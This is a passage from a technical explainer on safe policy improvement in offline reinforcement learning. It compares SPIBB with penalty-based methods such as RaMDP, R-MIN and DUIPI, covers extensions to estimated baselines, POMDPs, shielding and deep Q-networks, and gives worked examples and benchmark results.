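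The guarantee is therefore valid but of little practical use at these log sizes, since the policies did far better than the guaranteed 21.5. It also cannot certify an improvement, because the bound is always below the baseline unless ε is zero, in which case the policy cannot change. Scholl derives a slightly stronger version that adds the estimated gain from changing the action in the starting state. On this river, that gain would have to exceed 8 for the bound to rise above the baseline.

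A third method in the test, DUIPI by Schneegass and colleagues, had a much tighter bound. It estimates the variance of each action value and prefers actions whose values are more certain. With a million steps, its 1%-CVaR was 38.0 and its bound 37.6, well above the baseline. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it only reproduced the baseline without the baseline's random actions. Its bound is not proven in the same sense, because it approximates the variances, ignores correlations between estimates and assumes that the action values follow a normal distribution.

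## Is it safer to restrict the policy or to penalise uncertain actions?

In the published benchmarks, restricting the policy was safer when the baseline was good and there was little logged data, while penalising uncertain actions gave better results on average. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* sorts most methods in the field into these two groups. SPIBB and its variants restrict which policies the search can return, so they change the improvement step of policy iteration. The penalising methods allow any policy but lower the estimated value of actions with little data, so they usually change the evaluation step.

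### Four ways to penalise uncertainty

The robust MDP method evaluates each policy in the plausible model that is worst for it and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of ρ(π,M).

This takes polynomial time, whereas maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues add a safety test that returns the new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case, and otherwise returns the baseline. The method is then safe whenever Ξ contains the true model.

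RaMDP, the reward-adjusted MDP, subtracts a penalty from each reward and then solves an ordinary MDP. In the original version by Petrik and colleagues, the penalty is γR_max·e(s,a)/(1−γ), which treats every estimation error as if it could cost the agent the largest possible value. A policy's value in the adjusted model is then never above its true value, provided the error bounds hold. It is also never above the policy's worst case in the robust MDP, so RaMDP is simpler but even more cautious. Laroche and colleagues replaced the theoretical penalty with one that the user can tune:

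R̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a).

R-MIN reverses an exploration algorithm called R-MAX, which gives rarely tried actions the highest possible value so that the agent will try them. R-MIN gives them the lowest:

Q(s,a) = R_min/(1−γ) if N(s,a) ≤ N∧,

where R_min is the smallest possible reward. It does this in every evaluation round, so actions that lead to rare pairs lose value too. On the random MDPs, where the smallest reward is 0, R-MIN treats every rare pair as a dead end from which the agent never reaches the goal.

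DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration) estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

Q_u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ξ·√Var(Q(s,a)).

It computes the variance in rounds, along with the values themselves:

Var(Q(s,a)) ≈ Σ_s′ (γP̂(s′|s,a))² Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)² Var(Q(s′,a′)) + Σ_s′ (R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))² Var(P̂(s′|s,a)) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a)² Var(R̂(s,a,s′)).

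The three terms cover uncertainty about later values, transition probabilities and rewards. (The equation printed in the 2022 paper lacks the squares on the last two terms, but the general rule behind it requires them.)

DUIPI is called "diagonal" because it ignores correlations between errors. Suppose an action leads to four next states with equal probability, and each state's value has a standard deviation of 0.2. With γ = 0.95, DUIPI calculates a contribution of 0.095, because it assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel. If all four errors came from the same poorly observed later state, they would not cancel, and the correct figure would be 0.19. Schneegass and colleagues found that correlations mattered in a problem with six states and two actions but not in one with 18 states and four actions.

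### A good action with few examples

Suppose a run consists of a single choice between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and action B gives the same reward with probability 0.75. Otherwise the reward is 0. The baseline takes A 80% of the time and B 20%, so its performance is 0.55. The log has 20 decisions, in which A succeeded in 8 of 16 trials and B in 3 of 4, so both estimates happen to match the true probabilities.

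| Method | Setting | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of B | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Robust MDP, no safety test | δ = 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.84 | 0 | 0.50 |
| RaMDP | κ = 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R-MIN | N∧ = 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DUIPI | ξ = 3 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | N∧ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

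(For simplicity, the DUIPI row uses ordinary standard errors and always picks the action with the higher adjusted value.)

With these settings, all four penalising methods stop choosing B because it has less data than A, and they end up 0.05 below the baseline. SPIBB keeps B at its baseline probability. RaMDP with κ below 1 and DUIPI with ξ below about 2.7 would choose B every time and reach 0.75, so a small change in the setting can switch the policy from never choosing B to always choosing it.

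A penalty can also help. Suppose B really succeeds only a quarter of the time, and its three successes were luck, which happens in about 5% of such logs. The baseline's performance is then 0.45. With a strong penalty, the learned policy still chooses A and performance rises to 0.5, while SPIBB stays at 0.45. With a weak penalty, the learned policy chooses B and performance falls to 0.25.

Raising N∧ therefore moves SPIBB's policy toward the baseline, while raising a penalty moves the policy toward whatever the log covers best, even if the results there are poor. In this example, the robust MDP algorithm would avoid the loss by returning the baseline, because A's worst case of −0.30 is far below the baseline's best case and so fails the safety test.

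### The 2019 experiments

Laroche and colleagues reported results for robust MDPs and RaMDP without their safety tests, because the tests rejected every new policy. For robust MDPs, this happened on all logs of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. The results therefore show how the penalties perform without the tests that make each algorithm safe.

On the gridworld, the robust MDP policies stayed in the centre and ignored the goal. The log contains the most data about the centre, where the agent predictably earns nothing. It contains less data about moves near the goal, so those moves look worse than earning nothing in the worst plausible model. These policies did worse than Basic RL on average, and their 1%-CVaR was too low to appear on the chart. Varying δ between 0.05 and 1 made little difference.

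For RaMDP, the researchers tried 21 values of κ between 0.0001 and 100. RaMDP also avoided the goal when κ was 0.004 or higher, and behaved like Basic RL when κ was 0.002 or lower. At 0.003, it shared the best mean performance with Π_≤b-SPIBB, but some of its runs on small logs were catastrophic. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, RaMDP no longer improved on Basic RL, presumably because all actions then had similar counts and so similar penalties.

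On the random MDPs, which algorithm did best depended on the baseline. With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), RaMDP and Basic RL performed best both on average and in the worst runs. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), RaMDP had the second-best mean, behind Π_≤b-SPIBB, but was unsafe. Across the full range of baselines, RaMDP was unsafe in many settings with strong baselines or small logs, while Π_≤b-SPIBB was always safe.

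RaMDP probably struggles with strong baselines for the same reason as Basic RL: lucky observations make rarely tried actions look too good. A penalty large enough to offset these overestimates may also keep the agent away from the goal.

Nadjahi and colleagues found the same narrow range in their own version of the benchmark. With η = 0.9, RaMDP stopped heading for the goal once κ reached 0.0035. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it performed worse than the baseline at almost every combination of κ and log size. Soft-SPIBB's performance changed much more gradually with its budget ε.

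### The 2022 comparison

Scholl and colleagues compared RaMDP, R-MIN and DUIPI with the SPIBB family over 10,000 runs on both the random MDPs and the Wet Chicken river. They left out robust MDPs and HCPI, which had performed poorly in the earlier papers.

The penalising methods generally had the best mean performance, especially on large logs, and RaMDP had the highest mean on the river benchmark. Several methods designed for safety also had a higher mean than Basic RL, so accounting for uncertainty can help even users who care only about average performance.

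In the worst 1% of runs, the methods that restrict the policy did better than those that penalise uncertain actions. On the random MDPs, the restricting methods led on small logs, and only DUIPI overtook them on large ones. On the river task, they led throughout. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the best of the SPIBB family on both measures.

DUIPI's good result on the random MDPs comes from combining a penalty with a restriction on the policy. The original algorithm sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the log, so the researchers gave such actions a probability of zero wherever possible. This greatly improved performance, and the published comparison includes only the modified version.

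The researchers attribute DUIPI's poor performance on the river benchmark to the difficulty of estimating variances there. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since the tuned value of ξ was only 0.5, whereas their separate test of safety bounds used a value above 2.33. In that test, which used a slightly more random baseline, DUIPI's 1%-CVaR was above the baseline's performance at every log size. The weaker penalty probably improved DUIPI's mean performance but made it less safe.

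### Settings that a real user cannot tune

The penalty settings, like SPIBB's thresholds, came from simulations with known answers. A user who has only logged data can't tell whether κ should be 0.002 or 0.004, yet these two values led to opposite failures on the gridworld.

Theory doesn't give a usable value either. Laroche and colleagues calculate that RaMDP's theoretical penalty is about 100/√N in their experiments. The agent would then lose 1 point each time it took an action with 10,000 observations, as much as it earns for reaching the goal. SPIBB's theoretical threshold is in the millions, which is just as impractical.

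Guessing too high is riskier with RaMDP than with SPIBB, however. If N∧ is too high, SPIBB returns the baseline and the user loses only a possible improvement. If κ is too high, RaMDP can return a policy far worse than the baseline. An unsure SPIBB user can therefore choose a high threshold, but RaMDP has no similarly safe choice of κ. Restoring RaMDP's safety test would solve this, but in these experiments the test always returned the baseline.

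The best κ also depends on the size of the rewards. In the 2022 comparison, it rose from 0.05 on the random MDPs to 2 on the river, where the boat can earn up to 4 points per step. The best N∧ for SPIBB only fell from 10 to 7, and for R-MIN it was 3 on both. These thresholds are numbers of observations, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change their best values.

Published values of κ may not be comparable. The value that worked best on the random MDPs in 2022, 0.05, is 14 times the value at which RaMDP stopped seeking the goal in 2019. The 2019 values are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With κ = 0.004 and γ = 0.95, the penalties on logged actions can lower a policy's value by at most 0.004/0.05 = 0.08. On the gridworld, even the baseline earns about 0.4 by reaching the goal, so a penalty this small should not stop the agent from seeking it. The 2019 code probably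 multiplied the penalty by a further factor.

DUIPI's ξ is easier to set without a simulator because it has a direct interpretation. If action values are normally distributed, ξ = 2.33 gives a lower limit that holds with 99% probability, and the user can compute this limit from the log. In the river test with 500,000 steps, the limit was 37.2, well above the baseline's 29.5, so a user who accepted DUIPI's approximations could have recognised a large improvement before deploying the policy. The 1%-CVaR was 37.7, and raising the confidence level to 99.9% lowered it to 35.4.

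### Pessimism relative to the baseline

Penalties have since become a standard tool in the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from fixed logs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents pessimism as a design principle in which the learner subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty at each state-action pair. The resulting policy avoids regions that the data cover poorly, even where the true value might be high.

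In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang analysed a method that penalises uncertain actions without requiring the new policy to stay close to the old one. They proved that in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the method matches the best guarantee that any method could offer, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. This optimality concerns the shortfall from the best policy on the hardest problems, and doesn't ensure that the new policy beats the baseline on a given problem.

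*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) identifies a hard case for penalties in problems with a single repeated choice. It analyses a rule that picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound. The proof of how badly this rule can do uses a problem in which the best action has the fewest logged samples and all other actions have fixed rewards. This is a more extreme version of the example with A and B.

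*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that strict policy constraints prevent methods from learning the optimal policy, and that the policy that generated the data may be hard to obtain.

Another approach applies pessimism to the difference between the new policy and the baseline, which is the policy that collected the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this relative pessimism. Its method maximises a lower bound on the new policy's gain over the baseline. The bound is zero for the baseline, so its maximum can't be negative. Under the paper's assumptions, the new policy is therefore no worse than the baseline whenever the method's main setting, β, is at least zero. Ordinary pessimism gives an improvement only for certain settings.

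*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea to reference policies that did not collect the data. It proves that the new policy performs at least as well as the reference for a range of settings known in advance.

In 2016, Petrik and colleagues posed an NP-hard problem with the same aim as relative pessimism. They also proposed a fast approximation that treats the transitions under the baseline's actions as known exactly. In 40 runs on a grid that modelled customers' visits to a website, the approximation did much better than robust MDPs and RaMDP when there were few samples. Laroche and colleagues left it out of their benchmarks, partly because it reduces to Basic RL when the baseline gives every action some probability. In the example with A and B, the approximation would treat both estimates as exact and always choose B.

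The exact relative criterion would keep the baseline in that example. With so few trials, B could plausibly be much better or much worse than A, so any change in their probabilities would do worse than the baseline in the worst case. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for one-off treatment decisions where hidden factors may have influenced the data. Whenever the range of plausible treatment effects includes zero, the best rule under the relative criterion keeps the baseline's decision.

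SPIBB follows a similar rule but uses only the number of observations. Suppose A and B had 10,000 trials each, with estimated values of 0.50 and 0.51. With the error bounds used for the robust MDP in the table, the plausible difference would range from about −0.05 to 0.07, so the relative criterion would keep the baseline. SPIBB with N∧ = 10 would switch entirely to B, risking a loss of about 0.04.

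## Which of SPIBB's assumptions can be relaxed?

SPIBB's theorem assumes that the user knows the baseline's action probabilities, that the baseline collected the log, and that each state contains everything that matters for the future. It also covers only expected return. Researchers have relaxed all four restrictions to some extent, but the user usually has to supply something else, such as more data or a list of dangerous states.

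### An unknown baseline

Physicians can't say how likely they would be to choose each of 25 treatments, but their records show how often they chose each one. Simão and colleagues use these frequencies as the baseline:

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the log. In a state that never occurs, every action gets the same probability. SPIBB then runs as before, with π̂_b in place of π_b.

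The estimated baseline π̂_b is poor in states with few visits. Suppose the log contains a single visit to a state, and on that visit the baseline took a bad action that it normally takes 5% of the time. Then π̂_b takes that action every time, and SPIBB copies it because the action is rare in the log.

Simão and colleagues give a theorem for any algorithm that comes with a safe-improvement guarantee. Replacing the true baseline with π̂_b adds

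(2R_max/(1−γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the loss ζ, where N is the number of runs in the log, and raises the probability of failure from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof splits the difference between the new policy and the true baseline into two parts:

1. **The new policy against the estimated baseline.** The log is at least as likely under π̂_b as under the true baseline. The proof therefore treats π̂_b as the policy that collected the data and applies the original guarantee.
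2. **The estimated baseline against the true one.** A policy's performance is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its discounted visits times the expected reward. The two performances therefore differ by at most R_max times the total difference in visits.

The proof bounds the difference in visits by comparing both policies with the log. Replacing one of the N runs changes the share of logged visits in any set of state-action pairs by at most 1/N, so the log is unlikely to be far from the true baseline's expected visits. The term 3|S||A| comes from the 2^(|S||A|) possible sets of pairs. The researchers argue that π̂_b should match the log even more closely, because it was computed from the log, so they use the same bound for it. This gives the factor of 2.

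Both parts contain an informal step. The original guarantee applies to a baseline fixed before the data arrive, but π̂_b changes with every log. The claim that π̂_b must match the log more closely is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

The extra term depends on the number of runs, not the number of decisions, because decisions within a run depend on each other. Raising N∧ doesn't reduce it. If it did, a user could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance. The term also grows with the square root of the number of actions, while the original bound grows only logarithmically. In the first sepsis study, which had 100 states, 25 treatments and 19,275 patients, the term is about 1,770 for δ′ = 0.05, although returns lie between −100 and 100.

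In experiments, the algorithms performed almost as well with an estimated baseline as with the true one. Simão and colleagues used the random MDPs from the 2019 SPIBB benchmark with a strong baseline (η = 0.9). They set N∧ = 7 and ε = 0.5 and ran 250,000 repetitions on logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. They measured safety by the 1%-quantile, the performance level that 99% of the learned policies reach. This is less strict than the 1%-CVaR because it ignores how bad the remaining 1% are.

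On small logs, the estimated baseline π̂_b performed slightly worse than the true baseline on average and much worse at the 1%-quantile. SPIBB's 1%-quantile on these logs was close to that of π̂_b. With about 100 runs or more (roughly 20 visits per state), SPIBB was about as safe with π̂_b as with the true baseline. Basic RL and RaMDP often returned policies far worse than π̂_b.

On average, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that errors in π̂_b don't cancel out, because the new policy benefits when π̂_b takes the best action in a state too often, and can avoid a state when π̂_b takes a bad action there too often.

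Another possible reason is that π̂_b never takes an action missing from the log. In the earlier example with a million actions, Π_b-SPIBB lowered performance from 0.45 to 0.4 because the true baseline gave 37% of its probability to unseen actions, which had zero value in M̂. π̂_b gives those actions zero probability, so the value of continuing is correctly estimated as 0.5. SPIBB then always continues, which raises performance to 0.5.

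*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) is less favourable and states that SPIBB's performance deteriorates significantly when the baseline has to be estimated. The results may differ because the problems are different, since Simão and colleagues also found a larger loss in a helicopter task with continuous states, where exact counts are impossible. The 2024 method doesn't need to know the baseline. When it finds no high-confidence improvement, it returns a "defer" flag and leaves the decision to whoever currently makes it. This would suit a hospital, where the physician is still present, but not a device that has to act alone.

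### Data from another policy

A company may want to improve one policy using a log that another policy produced. The proof of SPIBB's theorem doesn't cover this case, but Laroche and colleagues tested it on the gridworld. They collected the data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, and kept the same baseline for rare pairs.

With N∧ = 20, both SPIBB variants still clearly outperformed the other methods in the worst 1% of runs. Improving on the baseline with HCPI was harder than before. However, SPIBB was no longer completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the log had 20 or fewer trajectories.

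Trajectory length probably explains this. A random walk between opposite corners of the grid takes roughly 100 steps, so 20 trajectories contain about 2,000 steps, or an average of 20 per state-action pair. With a threshold of 10, most pairs count as well observed, so SPIBB behaves much like Basic RL, which became safe only at 100 trajectories.

Π_b-SPIBB also performed slightly better than Π_≤b-SPIBB, reversing their earlier ranking. In random data, a low count is no longer a sign of a poor action, so Π_≤b-SPIBB loses the advantage it had from dropping rare actions.

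Mistakes can also do more harm with random data. Suppose the baseline takes one of four actions 70% of the time, and the log contains 20 visits to the state. That action would appear about 14 times if the baseline collected the log, but only about five times if actions were chosen uniformly at random. With N∧ = 10, the action is rare in the random data, so Π_≤b-SPIBB can cut its probability from 70% to zero based on five trials, while Π_b-SPIBB keeps it at 70%.

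A uniformly random policy is a favourable choice because it tries every action. Suppose instead that a run starts with a choice between two doors. The right door gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the run. The left door leads to a room where action X gives a reward of 1 and action Y gives nothing. The baseline picks each door half the time and always takes X in the room, so with γ = 0.95 its performance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675.

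If the policy that collected the data also used both doors but always took Y, the log contains no trial of X. SPIBB correctly keeps X in the room. But if M̂ treats unseen actions as ending the run without reward, the left door appears worth 0, so SPIBB always takes the right door and performance falls to 0.4. A longer log wouldn't help, because X would still be missing. SPIBB can therefore use data from another policy only if that policy also tried the actions the baseline takes.

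### A state that the agent cannot fully observe

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the state. A robot might detect the walls around it without knowing which of several similar corridors it is in. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to partially observable problems. The method assumes that the baseline is a finite-state controller, a policy with limited memory. At each step, the controller is in one of several memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the action probabilities, and the node, observation and action determine the next node. In the simplest case, the memory holds the last k observations.

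The method treats each pair of memory node and observation as a state. It counts how often each action occurs for each pair, builds M̂ from these counts and runs Π_b-SPIBB as usual. The new policy is a controller that updates its memory in the same way but chooses actions differently.

The guarantee requires that finite histories suffice. Every history longer than k must be equivalent to one of length k or less, with the same expected rewards and the same probabilities for what follows. The pairs then form an ordinary MDP, and the loss is

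ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|𝒩||Z||A|2^|Z|/δ) ) − [ρ(π,M̂) − ρ(π_b,M̂)],

where |𝒩| is the number of memory nodes and |Z| the number of observations. Applying the original theorem directly would put the number of pairs, |𝒩||Z|, in the exponent. The exponent can be |Z| because the next node follows from the current pair, the action and the next observation, so only the observation is uncertain. With 121 nodes, 10 observations, four actions and δ = 0.05, this reduces the logarithm from about 851 to 19, and the required number of observations falls by a factor of about 45.

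If the agent can't fully observe the state, more data can make the result worse. Suppose a goal lies between two cells that look the same. The agent must move right from the left cell and left from the right cell, and a wrong move leaves it where it is. Runs start in either cell with equal probability, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.95. A baseline that picks a random direction at each step has a performance of about 0.95. Without memory, both directions appear to succeed half the time, so once both are well observed, SPIBB settles on whichever looks slightly better. The new policy reaches the goal in one step from one cell and never from the other, so its performance is 0.5, while the estimated model M̂ still predicts about 0.95. An agent that remembered its last move could avoid this by trying the other direction after a failure.

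Simão and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems:

- **Maze:** the agent sees only the walls around it. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 on other steps. A memory of two observations nearly satisfies the assumption.
- **Tiger:** a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 and gives an unreliable hint, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and opening the other door earns 10.
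- **Voicemail:** the agent has to save or delete a message without knowing what the user wants. It can ask at a cost of 1 but may misunderstand the answer. The correct choice earns 5, wrongly saving costs 10, and wrongly deleting costs 20.

No finite memory satisfies the assumption in Tiger or Voicemail. The researchers generated 500 logs for each combination of problem, baseline and log size, with sizes ranging from one to 10,000 trajectories. The 1%-CVaR is therefore the average of only the five worst runs.

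Basic RL often did much worse than the baseline, and on small logs it did worse even on average. In the maze, SPIBB was reliable with N∧ = 5, with a drop only in the 1%-CVaR. In Tiger and Voicemail, it was slightly unreliable at that threshold when the baseline remembered two observations. Either raising N∧ to 20 or letting the new policy remember a third observation reduced the problem.

In Voicemail, SPIBB could perform much worse than a baseline that used only the current observation, and raising N∧ to 50 did not ensure an improvement. As in the two-cell example, SPIBB replaced a random policy with a deterministic one that needed more memory. When the new policy also remembered the previous observation, SPIBB with N∧ = 50 reliably improved on the baseline.

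More memory also leaves less data for each memory node. With 10 possible observations, having the controller remember one more observation multiplies the number of nodes by about 11. The method also assumes that the baseline acted only on the recorded history. Physicians, for example, may respond to things that were never recorded, which a longer memory can't recover.

### Staying out of unsafe states

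SPIBB's guarantee doesn't keep a policy out of dangerous states, and even the multi-objective version only requires the policy to be about as safe as the baseline.

Galesloot and colleagues (May 2026) set an absolute limit with a shield, a rule that removes risky actions before SPIBB optimises the policy. The user must say which states are unsafe and which are targets, and must know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The method then has three steps:

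1. Give every possible transition an interval of plausible probabilities, with a margin of √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N(s,a))) on either side of the estimate. Here δ_T is the total permitted failure probability δ_I divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action in each state, find the probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards.
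3. Allow the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the user accepts.

Suppose an action leads either to the target or to a trap, and it has led to the trap in 2% of its trials. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and δ_I = 0.1, the margin after 100 trials is about 22 percentage points, so the worst-case risk is about 24%. After 1,000 trials, the margin is about 7 points and the worst-case risk is about 9%. With θ = 0.2, the shield therefore blocks the action after 100 trials but allows it after 1,000.

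The shield also changes the baseline by dividing the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. In the earlier four-action state, the baseline probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the shield blocks only action 4, they become about 0.17, 0.47, 0.37 and 0. SPIBB then keeps the rare action 1 at 0.17 and gives the remaining 0.83 to action 3. A rare action can thus become more likely than it was under the original baseline, which neither Π_b-SPIBB nor Π_≤b-SPIBB would allow. SPIBB's improvement guarantee is also relative to the shielded baseline, so it no longer ensures that the new policy will perform as well as the original one.

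With probability at least 1 − δ_I, every action the shield allows leaves the agent able to reach a target in the true environment with probability at least 1 − θ. This limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. Suppose each of ten consecutive actions carries a 10% risk of falling into a trap, and the agent could avoid all further risk after any of them. With θ = 0.2, the shield can allow all ten, but an agent that takes them all falls into a trap 65% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risks deliberately, to keep the computation manageable.

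The guarantee also requires at least one allowed action in every state. With the numbers above, an action that could lead directly to a trap needs about 120 observations to be allowed, even if none of them led to a trap. Small logs can therefore leave some states with no allowed action. In those states, the method uses the actions that come closest to being allowed, and the guarantee no longer applies.

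The experiments covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each and a baseline estimated from the log:

| Benchmark | States | Danger | N∧ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | five traps | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | waterfall | 7 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in the ice | 3 | 0.2 |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | two moving ghosts | 3 | 0.01 |

On small logs, SPIBB generally did better with the shield than without it, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. On large logs, the two versions performed similarly. The difference was greatest in Pac-Man, where, at every log size, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better than the average run without it. In Frozen Lake, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. On the smallest logs, they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. A shielded version of DUIPI showed similar gains.

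Part of the advantage probably comes from the extra information, since ordinary SPIBB doesn't know which states are unsafe or which transitions are possible. The experiments also measured safety mainly by return. Every unsafe state carried a negative reward, so a negative return means that a policy sometimes reached one, but a policy can reach unsafe states and still have a positive return. In Wet Chicken, the target is the row next to the waterfall, so a boat that gets there has met the safety requirement even if it goes over the edge on the next step.

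The right θ depends on the amount of data. Galesloot and colleagues chose values that worked well on small logs and used them for logs of all sizes. As the log grew and the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed more risky actions, and on some benchmarks the shielded baseline became worse. A stricter θ would prevent this on large logs, but on small ones it could leave more states with no allowed action.

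## Does SPIBB work when states are too many to count?

SPIBB's developers got the method to work on a simulated helicopter with continuous states by replacing exact counts with approximate ones, but SPIBB's guarantee doesn't cover this version. Other researchers have since made the exact algorithm practical for larger finite problems, or applied some of its ideas to agents that learn from images as they play.

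Exact counts are useless when states are continuous. A helicopter's position and velocity are real numbers, so it practically never visits the same state twice. No state-action pair then has a count above 1, so with any threshold above 1, SPIBB treats every pair as rare and returns the baseline, however long the log is.

### Counting similar states

A pseudo-count estimates how much a log reveals about a state-action pair by including evidence from similar pairs. Laroche and colleagues used a simple version based on distance:

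Ñ(s,a) = Σ_i max(0, 1 − d(s,s_i)).

The sum runs over all logged trials of action a, s_i is the state in which trial i occurred, and d is the Euclidean distance. A trial in the same state adds 1, a nearby trial adds a fraction, and a trial 1 or more away adds nothing.

Suppose the log contains four trials of an action, at distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.6 from the current state. They add 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4 to the pseudo-count, for a total of 3.1. This is above a threshold of N∧ = 3, so the action counts as well observed even though the log contains no trial of it in this exact state.

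The result depends on how quickly similarity fades with distance. Nadjahi and colleagues give the similarity formula for the same helicopter task as max(0, 1 − 5d), which ignores any trial at a distance of 0.2 or more. The four trials add 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.5 and the action is rare. In their study of estimated baselines, Simão and colleagues made the cut-off distance a separate setting. The same value of N∧ can therefore mean different things in different papers.

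Distance is a reasonable measure for the helicopter because four numbers describe its state, and similar positions and velocities usually lead to similar outcomes. It works badly for images. Suppose a dark game screen has 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and a white ball covers four of them. If the ball jumps to another part of the screen, eight pixels change by 1, so the distance is √8 ≈ 2.8. If the whole screen instead becomes 0.05 brighter, nothing important changes, but the distance is larger, at about √(10,000 × 0.05²) = 5. Both distances are far above 1, so neither changed screen would count as evidence about the original.

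The method is slow too, because it compares every logged state with every other. Laroche and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to compute the counts for 10,000 transitions, and the time grows with the square of the number of transitions, so a million would take about 139 days. Before each action, the finished policy also has to compare the new state with the whole log to determine which actions are rare there.

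### SPIBB-DQN and the helicopter

SPIBB-DQN trains a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in a given state. It uses the model-free update target described earlier, with pseudo-counts in place of counts. With N∧ = 0, SPIBB-DQN is an ordinary DQN trained on a fixed log.

In the test task, a helicopter starts near the bottom left corner of a square with sides of length 1 and tries to leave it near the top right corner. At each step, it can accelerate forward, accelerate backward or do neither in each of two dimensions, which gives nine actions. Random noise disturbs its position and velocity. If its speed in either dimension reaches 1, the motor melts and the run ends with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the run ends when the helicopter leaves the square, with a reward of

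1/(distance to the target corner) − 4,

limited to the range from −1 to 10. Leaving at a distance of 0.25 earns 0, and leaving within about 0.07 earns the maximum of 10.

Laroche and colleagues made the baseline by training a DQN that could interact with the simulator, stopping before it had fully converged, and randomising its choices. They then used it to generate logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. For each size and setting, they did 300 training runs, 15 on each of 20 logs. They measured safety by the 10%-CVaR, the average performance of the worst 30 runs.

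Ordinary DQN performed much worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR was −1, the lowest possible value. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's mean with N∧ = 1 or higher and on its 10%-CVaR with N∧ = 8 or higher.

Some of DQN's unreliability came from the training process. In a preliminary experiment with a single log, DQN learned very different policies depending on the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on that log once N∧ was at least 4. SPIBB's theorem doesn't cover this risk, because it applies to the exact algorithm, which always finds an optimal policy for its model.

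The experiments also varied the noise in the environment. With less noise, the baseline performed better and was harder to improve on. With a lot of noise, aiming at the corner was too hard for any policy to do well, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline.

### Soft-SPIBB-DQN

Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller logs and added Soft-SPIBB-DQN, which uses the approximate Soft-SPIBB solver. Soft-SPIBB-DQN uses 1/√Ñ(s,a) as its error function because the usual formula contains the number of states, which is infinite here. The baseline had a mean of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. The table gives the mean followed by the 10%-CVaR for each method's best setting.

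| Transitions | Soft-SPIBB-DQN | SPIBB-DQN | RaMDP | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.72 / 1.88 | 2.74 / 1.91 | not reported | −0.91 / −1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.61 / 2.69 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 / −1.00 |

Soft-SPIBB-DQN had a clear lead only on the largest log. It was less sensitive to its setting than SPIBB-DQN but took about 50% longer to run. At 10,000 transitions, both methods' averages over their worst tenth of runs were still above the baseline's mean.

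The baseline is a single fixed policy, so its 10%-CVaR should equal its mean. The gap of 0.71 comes from measurement error, because each test lasted only 1,000 steps. The same error lowers the 10%-CVaR of every other method, so the learned policies were probably safer than they appear here.

RaMDP's result at 10,000 transitions is better than earlier work suggested. Laroche and colleagues had tried penalties κ between 0.001 and 0.1 and reported that RaMDP stayed far below the baseline. Simão and colleagues later used κ = 1 for logs of this size, ten times the largest penalty in the earlier test, so RaMDP probably did poorly in that test because the penalties were too small.

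### Learning the baseline from the log as well

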